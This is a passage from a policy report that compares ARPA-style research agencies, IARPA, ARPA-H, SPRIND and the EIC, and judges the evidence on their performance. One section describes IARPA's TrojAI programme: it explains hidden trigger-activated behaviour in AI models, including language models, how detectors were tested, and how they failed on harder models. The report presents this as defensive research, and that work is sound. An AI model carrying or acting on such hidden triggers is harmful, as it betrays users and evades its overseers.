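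Agencies made little use of either method. For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022), Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew about the market or ACE. One of them estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited the market, although it had collected about 190,000 forecasts. None of the interviewees knew of any attempt to put forecasts from ACE's methods into a finished report, though the Good Judgment Project's training course circulated among analysts.

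The market also had no permanent operator. The National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments for the whole intelligence community, took it on and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a mature system was outside the agency's mandate, and funding ended in 2020. In *Collaborative Intelligence* (December 2024), Turan, Hickman and Barrett were still urging the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to adopt crowd forecasting.

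Samotin and colleagues asked how new forecasting projects could get past the research stage. Sixty per cent of the answers mentioned bureaucratic politics, such as analysts having no career incentive to use the forecasts, and 56 per cent mentioned decision-makers' lack of interest in numerical probabilities. Only 8 per cent mentioned that the tools were hard to use or understand. The sample was small and came mostly from the researchers' own contacts, and Friedman has also published with the leaders of the Good Judgment Project. But people who favoured the methods had little reason to understate how much they were used.

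### TrojAI and hidden behaviour in AI models

In this programme, a trojan is malicious behaviour that someone has hidden in an AI model. The model works normally until its input contains a particular trigger. AFCEA, an association for defence communications specialists, gives the example of a system that distinguishes soldiers from civilians but might classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. A buyer who tested the model on ordinary data would not notice the trojan.

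IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019, began work in 2020 and extended the programme in 2022. By 2024, ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International were leading the four research teams, according to an IARPA factsheet (2024). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the main tests. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe the results in the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, published that January.

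The testers built 19,264 models in 27 datasets, and roughly half of the models contained trojans. They started with image classifiers in June 2020 and had moved on to language models and cybersecurity tools by the end of 2024. In a typical detection round, NIST released some models for practice and kept the rest secret. The teams sent in their software, and NIST ran it on machines with no internet access, so the teams couldn't inspect the secret models themselves and help their software find the right answer.

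Teams could submit new versions about every 12 hours, so they might have gradually tuned their software to the secret test. NIST kept a second set of models to check for this. In the first round, several teams also met the success criteria on that set, according to NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020).

Each detector gave a probability that a model contained a trojan. NIST first scored these probabilities with cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, so teams learned to avoid extreme answers and spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities. The programme later made ROC-AUC its main metric. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen trojaned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

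Two approaches to detecting hidden behaviour emerged. Weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's internal numbers, is fast and works best on small models. Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It needs much more computing power, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably more successful, especially as models grew larger.

The detectors' limits were clearest with large language models. In a round in April 2024, four teams got perfect scores on a secret test of 12 models. The testers then ran the same detectors on 12 harder models left out of the official test. Results varied widely, and the worst were close to guessing. A similar check on an earlier round with question-answering models had found only a small drop in performance.

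False alarms were a problem throughout. Clean models can learn misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and these can look like trojans to a detector. Detectors also needed substantial reworking for each new type of model.

In 2024 the programme began to test ways of removing trojans. NIST scored each method by multiplying the share of the attack's success it removed by the share of the model's normal ability it kept. A method that halved the attack's success and kept 90 per cent of the model's ability would score 0.45. The best score on the language-model leaderboard in late December 2024 was 0.52. An entry with the same name as NIST's example software scored 0.45, ahead of four of the other six entries. Reese and colleagues say that complete removal is still unsolved.

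The largest models tested had 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The programme did not cover larger frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems), advanced reasoning models or AI agents. Its results therefore provide little evidence about whether anyone could find a trojan in today's leading systems.

TrojAI produced public datasets and, by Reese's count, more than 150 publications. The final report has a section on commercial and governmental impact, but it doesn't name any agency that uses the detectors.

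### What independent testing adds

An IARPA manager who cuts a team can cite a score that other people calculated. This makes the decision easier to check and partly addresses the worry about weak accountability. DARPA also uses independent testing in some programmes, such as HACMS, where it hired hackers to attack the programme's vehicles, but IARPA has made such testing standard practice.

Testing can also provide evidence about a programme's design. TrojAI's testers found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from the same team. This supports funding rival approaches, although the benefit was less consistent on the second set of secret models.

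But a manager can still choose the wrong thing to measure. ACE rewarded accurate probabilities, but many of the intended users did not want probabilities. Dropping teams because of low scores can also lose useful research. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the losing teams made important discoveries, including a way to tell group members who contribute to the group's accuracy from free riders.

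TrojAI's testers were independent of the research teams but not of IARPA, which paid for their work. The programme manager, the testers and the research teams wrote the final report together, so it is not an outside evaluation, though the many unflattering results it includes make it more credible. There seems to be no public comparison of similar programmes with and without independent testing, so the effect of such testing on the quality of research is unknown.

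### What outsiders cannot judge

Most of IARPA's research is unclassified, and its teams can publish freely. Secrecy matters more after the research ends, because outsiders usually cannot see whether an agency uses a tool or whether the tool improves its decisions. Samotin and colleagues had to rely on anonymous interviews to study a programme whose forecasting results were public. Programmes with more sensitive results may be harder to study, so ACE and TrojAI may not be typical. IARPA's itemised budget is not public either, so outsiders cannot properly compare costs with results.

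New programme managers at IARPA need a high-level security clearance before they can start, which takes several months and sometimes more than a year. IARPA therefore lacks the quick hiring that Azoulay and colleagues count as part of the ARPA model.

No public evaluation of the whole agency appears to exist, and certainly none as well known as the National Academies' assessment of ARPA-E. Bonvillian admits that IARPA's success is hard to measure. Besides Matheny's 70 per cent figure, he cites outside recognition, such as the journal *Science* choosing quantum research that IARPA had supported as its breakthrough of 2010. His account predates the reorganisation of US intelligence offices that began in 2025. Samotin and colleagues suggest that the intelligence community could sponsor a classified study, with a more representative sample of its staff, of why it made so little use of crowd forecasting.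 Such a study could help officials fix the problem, but the public might never see the results.

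## Can ARPA-H be judged yet?

ARPA-H, the US health research agency, has copied many of DARPA's procedures, but there is no good evidence yet on whether they have improved health research. The agency hired its first employee in April 2022 and was still launching programmes in 2026. Most of its published results are its own accounts of laboratory work and prototypes. Official auditors have examined its hiring and its coordination with other funders, but not the quality of its science.

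### Why health is a hard field for the model

ARPA-H has no in-house buyer like DARPA's, so a new treatment depends on several independent decision-makers. A regulator must accept that it is safe and effective, insurers must agree to pay for it, and hospitals must change how they work. Renaissance Philanthropy warns in its benchmark that these barriers can matter more than technical progress.

The Biden White House acknowledged the problem when it proposed the agency. Its concept paper, quoted in a briefing for Congress, *Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H)* (Sekar and Gallo, 2023), also points out that scientists understand biological systems much less well than engineered ones. This makes milestones harder to set, because a treatment can meet every laboratory target and still fail in patients.

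ARPA-H has adapted DARPA's model in response. It added two questions to Heilmeier's list, one about cost and access for all patients and one about how people might misunderstand or misuse the results. It can pay the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical products, for time spent advising on its priority projects. It also has a transition office, and it set up two "hubs", one for testing products with users and one for finding investors.

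### The agency's powers

ARPA-H is part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's largest funder of medical research, which awards most of its money through peer review. Supporters of this placement expected it to encourage collaboration and prevent duplication, while critics thought NIH's cautious culture would spread to the new agency.

Under Congress's compromise, set out in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, *The Public Health and Welfare*, ARPA-H's director reports to the health secretary rather than the head of NIH, and the agency's research is exempt from NIH peer review. The agency must keep its offices away from NIH's campuses and generally cannot hire anyone who has worked at NIH in the previous three years. Renee Wegrzyn, the first director, said the arrangement had helped at the start because NIH handled computing and security checks while her team recruited programme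 managers.

The director can hire scientific staff outside civil-service rules and pay them up to the President's salary. In fiscal 2025 the average salary for staff on flexible pay was about $262,000, compared with $159,000 for those on the standard federal scale, according to ARPA-H's 2027 budget request. Programme managers serve three-year terms, renewable once.

ARPA-H mainly uses cooperative agreements and "other transactions". Other transactions are agreements that fall outside the rules for grants and ordinary government contracts, so the two sides can negotiate terms such as who owns an invention. A manager who wants to use one must explain to the director why it is essential, get approval, and report on the work every year.

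These agreements give managers a lot of control over research teams. ARPA-H told applicants at a November 2024 event that teams are typically paid only after they complete a milestone and the manager approves the work. A manager can also cut part of a project or push the team towards a more promising approach, but the director holds the formal power to end a project or programme.

### What official reviewers have found

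The Government Accountability Office (GAO) published two audits of ARPA-H's operations in 2024. *Biomedical Research* (2024), published in February, examined how four health agencies, including ARPA-H and NIH, avoid paying for the same research twice. It found that all four had checks in place, but that a committee for coordinating ARPA-H with other agencies had only a draft charter, which did not explain how members would help avoid duplication. GAO recommended completing the charter, and closed the recommendation after ARPA-H provided the final version in September 2024. The charter was a reasonable first step, but it does not show that duplication fell.

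The December audit, also titled *Biomedical Research* (2024), covered hiring. By July 2024 ARPA-H had 118 staff. Of these, 66 held scientific posts, including 15 programme managers. ARPA-H had hired 46 of the 66 under a special authority that bypasses normal federal appointment rules. Candidates for programme manager spent two to three months in interviews, presenting and defending programme ideas, much as they do at ARPA-E.

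ARPA-H had no process for working out which skills it would need or how to recruit and keep people with them. GAO recommended creating one, checking whether recruitment was reaching a diverse range of scientists, and assessing whether pay incentives worked. ARPA-H agreed with all three recommendations, but GAO still listed them as open in September 2026. This means GAO had not confirmed that the agency had carried them out, though it may have taken some steps.

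Staffing has fallen well short of the agency's plans. ARPA-H told GAO it expected to have 205 staff by the end of fiscal 2026, but its latest budget request estimates the equivalent of 132 full-time staff for that year and the next. The request also reports the following performance measures:

| Measure | Fiscal 2025 result | Fiscal 2025 target | Fiscal 2027 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme managers in post | 27 | 50 | 50 |
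| Share of funds committed within a year of Congress providing them | 6.9% | 60% | 60% |
| Days between a board's approval of a programme and notice to Congress of its launch | 39 | None | 30 |
| Use of the two hubs by programmes and projects | 18 | None | Measure dropped |
| Share of programmes with teams from at least two industries | Not reported | None | Set a baseline |
| Share of new programmes and projects with a plan for data sharing and reproducibility | Not reported | None | 75% |

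The 6.9 per cent figure is the most worrying, because speed is supposed to be one of the model's advantages. It doesn't mean the rest of the money was lost; Congress gave ARPA-H three fiscal years to commit its 2023 funds, for example. But a long delay leaves managers less time to run a programme before their terms end.

All six measures track the agency's activity rather than the quality of its research or the benefit to patients, so ARPA-H could meet every target and still fail at its purpose.

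There is even less official evidence on contracting. The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) reviewed 15 of NIH's other transactions in *Gaps in NIH’s Oversight Put Millions in Funding for Other Transactions* (2025). Staff had not fully justified using this type of agreement for 12 of them, and had done little to manage the risks for 12. NIH accepted all four recommendations but pointed out that the review had found no fraud or waste. The review excluded agreements funded solely by ARPA-H, so it shows what can go wrong with these agreements but doesn't assess how well ARPA-H manages its own.

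### Evidence that ARPA-H works like DARPA

ARPA-H's rules on hiring, contracts and fixed terms closely follow DARPA's, as do its Heilmeier questions and milestone payments. Both of ARPA-H's directors came from DARPA's biological technologies office. Wegrzyn had been a programme manager there, and her successor, Alicia Jackson, had been its deputy director, as BioSpace reported in *Former DARPA Official Jackson Named ARPA-H Head*.

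It is harder to tell how managers use their powers. Jackson wrote in the budget request that when projects miss milestones, "we end them quickly", but the request doesn't include the names or number of projects that ARPA-H ended. Outsiders can confirm that managers are allowed to stop weak work, but to confirm that they do, outsiders would need internal records like those the National Academies used to study terminations at ARPA-E.

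It is also unclear how freely managers can choose problems. ARPA-H's priorities moved from cancer towards chronic disease and AI after the change of administration in 2025, according to Mondaq's *ARPA-H Emerges as Top Longevity Agency Amid Funding and Staffing Fluctuations*. The budget request describes managers as designing programmes that "align with administration priorities". This weakens the claim that programme ideas come entirely from managers, though they could still have plenty of room, since DARPA's managers also work within a mission set by others.

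### An eye-transplant programme from launch to 2026

ARPA-H launched THEA (Transplantation of Human Eye Allografts) in 2024 to develop whole-eye transplants that restore sight. Surgeons would have to keep a donor eye alive outside the body and then get nerves to grow from it to the recipient's brain, so the programme funds work on both problems.

In April 2026 ARPA-H reported three results, all of which it described as firsts, from what it said was six months of work:

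- *Preservation.* Teams removed whole donor eyes, transported and tested them, and kept them viable.
- *Nerve growth.* Key nerve cells grew past the optic chiasm, where the nerves from the two eyes meet on their way to the brain.
- *Nerve repair.* An electrical field made a severed optic nerve regrow.

These would be important steps towards the programme's goal, but ARPA-H did not report that anyone had regained sight. Its summary does not give the number of eyes, how long they stayed viable, or whether the nerve experiments used people or animals. It also doesn't mention THEA's manager dropping any team or changing any milestone. The results may be real advances, but they provide no evidence that active management produced them.

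Even after a successful transplant, doctors would need to show that the operation restores useful vision and that the benefit outweighs the risks of surgery and of suppressing the immune system. For the operation to reach patients, hospitals would then need trained surgeons and a supply of donor eyes, and insurers would have to agree to pay.

Other programmes have results that are easier to check. DIGIHEALS, launched in 2023, aims to protect hospitals from cyberattacks. ARPA-H says a team of six to eight trained people used a prototype to get a 20-bed emergency department back online 34 minutes after a ransomware attack, and it expected larger demonstrations in 2026. Another hospital could try to reproduce that result, but to judge the improvement it would also need to know how long recovery takes with existing methods.

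The most useful evidence may come from trials in patients. In February 2026 ARPA-H opened the first of three trials in its ADAPT programme, which adjusts cancer treatment as a tumour changes, according to Health IT Answers' *The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health*. The programme is moving forward, but whether it helps patients can't be judged until there are results.

### Impressive numbers and their limits

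Some of ARPA-H's figures are less informative than they sound. Its MATRIX project, which uses machine learning to look for new uses for existing drugs, has produced 66.7 million scores for how well a drug might treat a disease. The project covers more than 3,000 drugs and 22,000 diseases, which makes about 66 million possible pairs, so the number of scores reflects the size of the search rather than the number of promising treatments.

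ARPA-H also reports that MATRIX helped doctors find a drug combination for a man with POEMS syndrome, a rare blood disorder, after other treatments had failed. He recovered enough to leave intensive care. A single recovery can justify further testing but doesn't show how often the system's suggestions work.

HEART, a project to print a working human heart in under an hour, has a clearer measure of progress. The team has printed a full-sized heart structure in four hours, more than four times the target time. Printing the right shape doesn't show that the team can make a heart that beats and survives in a patient.

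ARPA-H has not published a comparison with similar projects under NIH's usual rules, so none of these examples shows that the ARPA model did better than peer review would have.

### The case for patience

Much of ARPA-H's portfolio is too new to judge. For example, according to Research!America's *ARPA-H Health Innovation Projects and Initiatives* (2026), ARPA-H launched Delphi in March 2026 to develop cheap sensors that track hormones and drug levels in the body. Programmes at agencies of this kind often last three to five years, so those launched in 2024 would finish between 2027 and 2029. Treatments would then need further trials and approval. The National Academies could not tell after six years whether ARPA-E would transform energy, and medicine has more barriers between the laboratory and the user.

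This is a good reason not to expect cures yet, but ARPA-H could already publish basic information about how it works, such as how many projects its managers have stopped, why they stopped them, and where the money went.

### The case that it duplicates other funders

NIH, the Department of Defense and the Department of Veterans Affairs all fund medical research, as do drug companies and charities. Azoulay and colleagues doubted that pharmaceuticals had a large gap for an ARPA to fill. Some of ARPA-H's tools also aren't new. NIH spent almost $900 million through other transactions in 2020, two years before ARPA-H existed.

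ARPA-H defends itself by saying that it funds different work from NIH. It calls NIH's research "curiosity-driven" and its own "use-driven". Fierce Biotech calls this distinction a fine line in *ARPA-H behind on efforts to prevent duplicative research, GAO says*. The White House originally made a more specific argument, that existing funders neglect projects that are very risky or expensive, need many organisations to work together, are too applied for universities, or have benefits too broad for one company to capture. Sekar and Gallo cite economic studies suggesting that both NIH and drug companies underinvest in high-risk research.

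Those studies support having an agency like ARPA-H, but they don't show that it chooses projects other funders would reject. Two funders may usefully work on the same disease if they try different approaches or check each other's results. Duplication is harmful when a funder pays for work that would have happened anyway, and GAO's audit of coordination did not measure how much of ARPA-H's portfolio is work of that kind.

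The law that established ARPA-H requires an outside evaluation and allows members of the National Academies to see confidential business information to carry it out. They could use this access to check whether proposals ARPA-H rejected got funding elsewhere, and whether the projects it funded had other funding offers.

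## Could Germany's SPRIND work like DARPA under German law?

Under German law, SPRIND can do much of what DARPA does. It runs contests in which several teams work on the same problem and the weaker teams lose their funding at each stage. Since the end of 2023 it has also had wide powers to invest in companies. But committees and outside juries make most of the choices that a DARPA manager would make alone. German law does not fully explain this difference, because the rules that hindered SPRIND most concerned money, pay and contracts rather than who makes decisions inside the agency.

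### A company owned by the state

SPRIND's full German name means "federal agency for leap innovations", which are inventions that transform a market or solve a major problem. A position paper by SPRIND's supervisory board traces the idea for the agency to government talks on innovation in 2017. Germany was good at gradual improvements, but its excellent basic research often failed to reach practical use. In 2018 the Commission of Experts for Research and Innovation, which advises the federal government, recommended a new agency to fill this gap. The commission has since stressed that the agency should be independent.

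The government founded SPRIND in Leipzig in December 2019 as a limited company owned entirely by the state. SPRIND is less independent than its company status suggests, because the government appoints its two managing directors and can overturn the supervisory board's decisions, although it says it has never done so. The board has up to ten members, including officials from three ministries.

Much of what is publicly known about SPRIND comes from *Bundesagentur für Sprunginnovationen* (Bundesregierung, 2026), the federal government's answer to parliamentary questions from the AfD party. An annex contains the full text of an evaluation that the research ministry commissioned. Berghäuser, Stolz and colleagues had already published a summary of the evaluation in *Evaluation der SPRIND GmbH* (2025).

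### The rules that slowed SPRIND down

German law generally stops bodies that depend on federal money from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. This made it harder for SPRIND to compete for staff with start-ups and investment firms. SPRIND also received its money in annual instalments, although its projects ran for several years. It had to agree many of its plans with several ministries.

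EU procurement law limited how much SPRIND could pay an inventor directly. SPRIND usually begins with a "validation contract", which funds a study of whether an idea could work. In 2024, a validation contract worth more than €221,000 required an EU-wide call for bids, in which a competitor could win the job of developing the inventor's own idea. SPRIND therefore kept the contracts below that limit. They usually lasted six to nine months, and by autumn 2024 SPRIND had awarded 90 of them from about 2,100 submissions.

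The most awkward restriction was EU state-aid law, which generally forbids governments from distorting competition by favouring particular companies. SPRIND could not simply fund a promising company for several years, so it set up wholly owned subsidiaries, which the state financed with loans for up to five years. The inventors kept their own companies and signed cooperation agreements with the subsidiaries.

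Some inventors liked this arrangement because it offered more money, for longer, than early investors usually provide. But the subsidiary could not sell anything, so it could not test its technology on customers. It also owned any inventions it produced. To take the technology to market, the inventors had to buy the rights back for several times the amount of the loan. Negotiating the agreement and setting up the subsidiary usually took six to nine months, and many inventors withdrew.

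Berghäuser and colleagues concluded that the subsidiaries were rather unsuitable for promoting leap innovations, because they created research companies instead of start-ups. They still recommended keeping subsidiaries as an option for projects that private investors rarely fund, such as technical infrastructure.

### What the Freedom Act changed

Parliament tried to remove these obstacles with the SPRIND Freedom Act, which took effect on 30 December 2023. The table summarises the law (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *SPRIND-Freiheitsgesetz*, 2023).

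| Section | What it provides | Main limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tasks and tools | SPRIND can award grants in its own name, buy shares, make loans and commission research | A contract with two ministries sets the details |
| 2. Supervision | The research ministry should focus on sound procedures and economical spending | The ministry has an unrestricted right to information |
| 3. Budget | SPRIND can manage up to 30% of its innovation funding itself, which lets it carry money into later years; half the income from selling shares or patents should go back into innovation funding | The annual budget law sets the details on income |
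| 4. Company stakes | SPRIND can set up project subsidiaries without the usual budget-law approval, and hold up to 25% of another company without federal consent | The finance ministry decides on larger stakes |
| 5. Pay | SPRIND can exceed federal pay levels, including at its subsidiaries and companies it part-owns | There must be compelling reasons |
| 6. Audit | The Federal Court of Audit can examine SPRIND's finances | SPRIND must sign an audit agreement with the court |
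| 7. Evaluation | The ministry must evaluate SPRIND's funding by the end of 2024, and its own supervision by January 2026 | None |
| 8. Liability | SPRIND must cover claims against the state for harm it causes deliberately or negligently | None |
| 9. Start date | The Act takes effect the day after publication | None |

If SPRIND wants to buy more than 25 per cent of a company, the finance ministry has four weeks to object. The purchase counts as approved unless the ministry objects, in which case it has three months from receiving the full application to decide. Several experts told parliament that this was too slow for a start-up trying to raise money. SPRIND's first investments were all below 25 per cent, so the delay had not yet mattered by late 2024.

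The Act could not change EU law, so SPRIND must still offer companies commercial terms or find an exemption from the state-aid rules. It has to check each award separately. When it buys shares, it always invests alongside others and usually gets the same rights as the main private investor, which makes it easier to show that the terms are commercial.

The ministry's supervision remained controversial. The upper house of parliament suggested restricting it to checking whether SPRIND obeyed the law, and several experts thought the supervisory board provided enough oversight. SPRIND's managers worried about extra paperwork. The evaluators defended limited supervision as a reasonable compromise, because SPRIND spends public money and an unpaid board may lack the time to check the details. According to the AfD's questions, a second evaluation in November 2025 found that the supervision had no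 discernible extra benefit. The federal government did not say whether it would end the supervision, but replied that the ministry and SPRIND were writing a paper on how to work together.

Others thought the reform was too narrow. The Startup-Verband (2023), Germany's start-up association, called the draft a significant improvement but warned that parts of it would often have no effect without amendments. The Netzwerk der Projektträger, a network of organisations that administer research grants for German ministries, argued in *Administrative Fesseln der Innovationsförderung abstreifen* (2023) that the same obstacles affected the whole innovation system. This criticism is fair, since the Act helped one agency and left the rules for other funders unchanged.

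### Speed and spending since the Act

SPRIND was already getting faster before the Act. In 2020–21 a submission took an average of 4.5 months to reach the committee that decides on validation contracts, and a successful applicant then waited another 4.25 months for the contract. In 2022–23 these times fell to 2.2 and 3.4 months.

Since then the number of submissions has grown faster than SPRIND's capacity to assess them:

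| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project submissions | 343 | 447 | 686 |
| Processing rate (target 80%) | 75% | 78% | 63.8% |
| Share judged to have leap-innovation potential (target 3%) | 7.4% | 4.4% | 16.7% |

The backlog continued into 2026. By 29 May, SPRIND had finished assessing only 123 of the 297 submissions it received in the first quarter. These figures don't show whether the Act sped up individual decisions, but they do show that legal freedom can't keep an agency fast if it has too few staff to handle demand.

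The jump in the share of promising projects is hard to interpret. Staff had told the evaluators that submissions were improving, but the evaluators had warned that a target for this share could tempt staff to judge projects too generously.

SPRIND's budget from the research and economics ministries rose from €14 million in 2019 to €216.5 million in 2024. It totalled about €607 million over those six years, so SPRIND is on course to exceed the often-quoted €1 billion over ten years. The German government puts SPRIND's investments at €259 million for 2024 and €401 million for 2025. It does not define these figures, but they are probably running totals or include commitments for later years, because the 2024 figure is larger than that year's budget.

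The new financial tools still play a small part. The 2025 figures include €13 million in shares, up from €5 million in 2024; €20.2 million in convertible loans (which can turn into shares), up from €12.5 million; and €4.3 million in grants, up from €0.2 million.

Two early decisions show how difficult it is to judge additionality. SPRIND considered investing in Reverion, a company that makes power plants, but withdrew because other investors were keen, in line with its rule of funding only what others will not. It did invest €5 million in Marvel Fusion, a nuclear fusion company that was raising €60 million from investors including Deutsche Telekom and several well-known venture capital firms. The evaluators counted both decisions as successes, but Marvel Fusion might well have raised the money without SPRIND.

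### How a staged challenge works

SPRIND's contests, which it calls challenges, are its closest equivalent to a DARPA programme. Staff collect possible topics from earlier submissions, conferences and outside contacts. After an internal committee approves a rough plan, staff work out the details with outside experts and present the detailed plan to the supervisory board.

Teams have six to eight weeks to apply. Between 2020 and 2023, each challenge attracted 20 to 70 applications. Staff invite a shortlist of teams to present their ideas to a jury. The jury has six members on average and typically includes scientists, industry experts and investors. It chooses the winners straight after the presentations, and they receive signed contracts within days.

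Most challenges have two or three stages. At the end of each stage, the teams submit a report and present their work again, and the jury decides which teams continue. The yearly average has ranged from six to nine teams per challenge.

According to Renaissance Philanthropy, SPRIND typically pays each team roughly €0.7 million in the first year, €1.5 million in the second and €2.5 million in the third. A team that stayed in for all three years would receive about €4.7 million. Both the funding and the number of stages vary. Reverion, for example, received €3 million in total as one of four finalists in a two-stage challenge on energy storage. SPRIND also runs shorter contests called "Funken" (sparks), which usually have smaller budgets.

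The challenges use pre-commercial procurement, a method introduced at European level in 2007 that lets public bodies buy research and development for products that do not yet exist. The original plan was to use ordinary grants, but these have detailed rules on spending and reporting. Under pre-commercial procurement, teams can largely spend the money as they like. They keep their patents but must give SPRIND a free, non-exclusive licence if it asks for one. SPRIND controls the spending mainly by deciding at the end of each stage whether a team deserves more. It needs approval only from its supervisory board, not from the research ministry. SPRIND launched its first challenge, on antiviral drugs, in November 2021, so it could legally run staged contests two years before the Freedom Act.

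The evaluators surveyed participants in 2024 and got 56 usable replies from 83 people. Of those who replied, 96 per cent thought challenges were a good way to support leap innovations, and over 70 per cent said their technology had matured as a result. Only about half said they had become more attractive to investors, and fewer than 40 per cent had found new partners or customers. The survey included teams that had dropped out, but not applicants who never got in. Everyone who replied had therefore received money from SPRIND, which probably made the answers more favourable.

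### Who decides?

No single person at SPRIND has the authority of a DARPA programme manager. When someone submits an idea outside a challenge, an analyst and an innovation manager each assess it, and then all the analysts and innovation managers discuss it. The final decision goes to a committee of managing directors and innovation managers, which SPRIND calls the "Board of Trüffelschwein" (truffle pig). A simple majority is enough, although the evaluators found that the margin had always been wider.

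SPRIND's innovation managers also look for new ideas and support the projects it funds, so their work partly resembles that of a DARPA manager. But they don't have sole control of a programme, and their jobs are more permanent. SPRIND usually hires people for two years and then offers them a permanent contract.

SPRIND relies on groups partly because it is open to every field. It has to compare fusion reactors with antiviral drugs, and no single manager could know enough about both. DARPA avoids much of this problem because each manager works in one field. The evaluators recommended that SPRIND involve an even broader range of outside experts.

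Juries have their own weaknesses. Only 62 per cent of the participants surveyed rated the transparency of the selection process as good or fairly good, and some criticised the choice of jury members. Complaints were strongest about the first challenge. A jury that meets at the end of a stage also cannot easily change a team's direction halfway through.

Renaissance Philanthropy treats SPRIND as an agency built around empowered managers, but that doesn't fit well with the evaluators' description of its committees. SPRIND is also a partial exception to the benchmark's claim that committees push agencies back towards ordinary grant-making. Its juries regularly drop teams because the contest rules require a selection at every stage. An agency may therefore be able to routinely stop weak work without giving one person the power to do so, though it loses some of the flexibility that person would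 have.

### How much the evaluation can show

Berghäuser and colleagues concluded that SPRIND had built a quick and flexible organisation that could pursue its mission effectively, especially after the Freedom Act. They praised the validation contracts and the challenges. However, they did not assess whether individual projects were leap innovations, and they did not compare the projects with similar ones funded in other ways. They relied heavily on interviews and surveys of SPRIND's staff, its board members and the people it had funded.

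The evaluators were not complete outsiders either, because Fraunhofer ISI, the research institute that led the work, was also running a pilot programme on patents with SPRIND. SPRIND's own managers shared the evaluation's harshest criticism, which was of the subsidiaries, so that criticism is not strong evidence of the evaluators' independence.

SPRIND's regular performance measures, like ARPA-H's, mostly count activity, such as submissions and contests. The government has decided against calculating a financial return, arguing that the benefits may take many years to appear. But since the start of 2026, SPRIND's contracts have required the projects it funds to keep reporting after their funding ends, which should make a later evaluation easier.

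### Stopped projects, early revenue and AI

SPRIND had funded 314 projects by the end of April 2026. According to the German government, 172 of them could not achieve the hoped-for breakthrough, so SPRIND did not fund them further. Outside its challenges, SPRIND has ended funding early for only three projects, at ARX Landsysteme, EMROD and Future Drive, because they missed milestones and did not meet their contracts. All three continued without SPRIND's money. SPRIND thus usually stops funding projects by letting short contracts end, and seldom cancels one.

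In a December 2025 survey, 81 of the 162 teams that replied said they had earned revenue, and the reported total for 2025 was about €71 million. Teams also reported raising about €2.80 in private money for every euro of public money. As with ARPA-E, this doesn't show how much of the private money was raised because of SPRIND's support. Another 73 teams did not reply, and they may have done worse.

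AI has so far been a small part of SPRIND's work. People interviewed for the evaluation said SPRIND still lacked suitable expertise in the field. By April 2026 SPRIND had run or started AI challenges called Deepfake Detection & Prevention, Composite Learning and Next Frontier AI Concepts. They accounted for about 1.5 per cent of the funding it had committed since 2019, compared with 26 per cent for energy projects and 24 per cent for medicine. Some of the 4.3 per cent that went to software projects outside the challenges may also have involved AI.

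## How much power do programme managers have at the European Innovation Council and in Japan?

The European Innovation Council (EIC), which funds new technology for the European Union, and two Japanese government programmes, ImPACT and Moonshot, adopted the title of programme manager but fitted it into older funding systems. EIC managers help to choose topics and projects, while outside evaluators score the proposals and an EU agency controls the grants. ImPACT managers could pick teams and move money, though some made little use of these powers. Moonshot, which replaced ImPACT, put a programme director above its managers. Official evaluators praised ImPACT's research but thought only 3 of its 16 programmes were on course to change industry or society. Their evidence does not show how much the managers' powers affected this result.

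### Who makes the decisions

The table shows who makes the main decisions about a programme in Europe and Japan. The Moonshot column is based on the recommendations for ImPACT's successor in *革新的研究開発推進プログラム（ImPACT）終了時評価報告書* (2020), the final evaluation of ImPACT. The evaluation is by the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, the Japanese government's main science policy body.

| Decision | EIC Pathfinder | EIC Transition | ImPACT | Moonshot |
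|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the topic | European Commission, partly from managers' ideas | Mostly applicants, building on earlier EU-funded research | Council set five broad themes; managers proposed programmes | Government sets specific goals |
| Chooses teams | Panel of outside evaluators, with the manager's guidance | Outside evaluators, with the manager observing | Manager, within a plan the council approved | Manager, under a director's supervision |
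| Moves money | EU agency, which fixes each grant at the start | EU agency | Manager within a programme; council between programmes | Manager and director, with larger shifts after stage reviews |
| Ends projects | EU agency | EU agency | Manager | Director and funding agency, after stage reviews |
| Signs contracts | EU agency | EU agency | Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) | Funding agency |

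### How EIC managers shape a portfolio

The EIC began in 2021 with a budget of €10 billion. According to a European Commission presentation, the Commission sets the EIC's strategy and adopts its work programme, a board advises, and an agency called EISMEA runs the funding and hosts the programme managers. The EIC doubled its programme managers from four to eight (European Innovation Council, 2022) and later had ten.

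Managers have the most influence in Pathfinder, which gives research teams up to €4 million to explore early ideas. *EIC Programme Managers*, a presentation by Sassen, an official at the agency, outlines their role. A manager studies a field and suggests a "challenge", which the Commission may put into the work programme. Teams apply, and outside evaluators score their proposals. The manager then guides the evaluators in choosing a portfolio, meaning a set of projects that work well together. This lets the manager argue for several routes to a goal, but the evaluators make the choice. Unlike an ARPA-E director, the manager cannot overrule them.

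An EIC manager also has little money to reallocate once projects have started. Pathfinder pays each team a lump sum set during the evaluation, according to European Commission guidance for applicants. Managers therefore rely more on persuasion. The Commission advises teams to set aside at least ten person-months for joint activities with other projects in their portfolio. Teams can also receive fixed-size "booster" grants, normally no more than three per project. The European Innovation Council's *EIC Pathfinder portfolio strategic plans* describe managers as looking for links between early research and possible markets.

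Managers have less say over Transition, which pays up to €2.5 million to develop the results of earlier EU-funded research. Sassen calls them "active observers" of the selection. A manager could spend years building a Pathfinder portfolio and still be unable to decide which of its technologies get Transition funding.

### Calls for a stronger role

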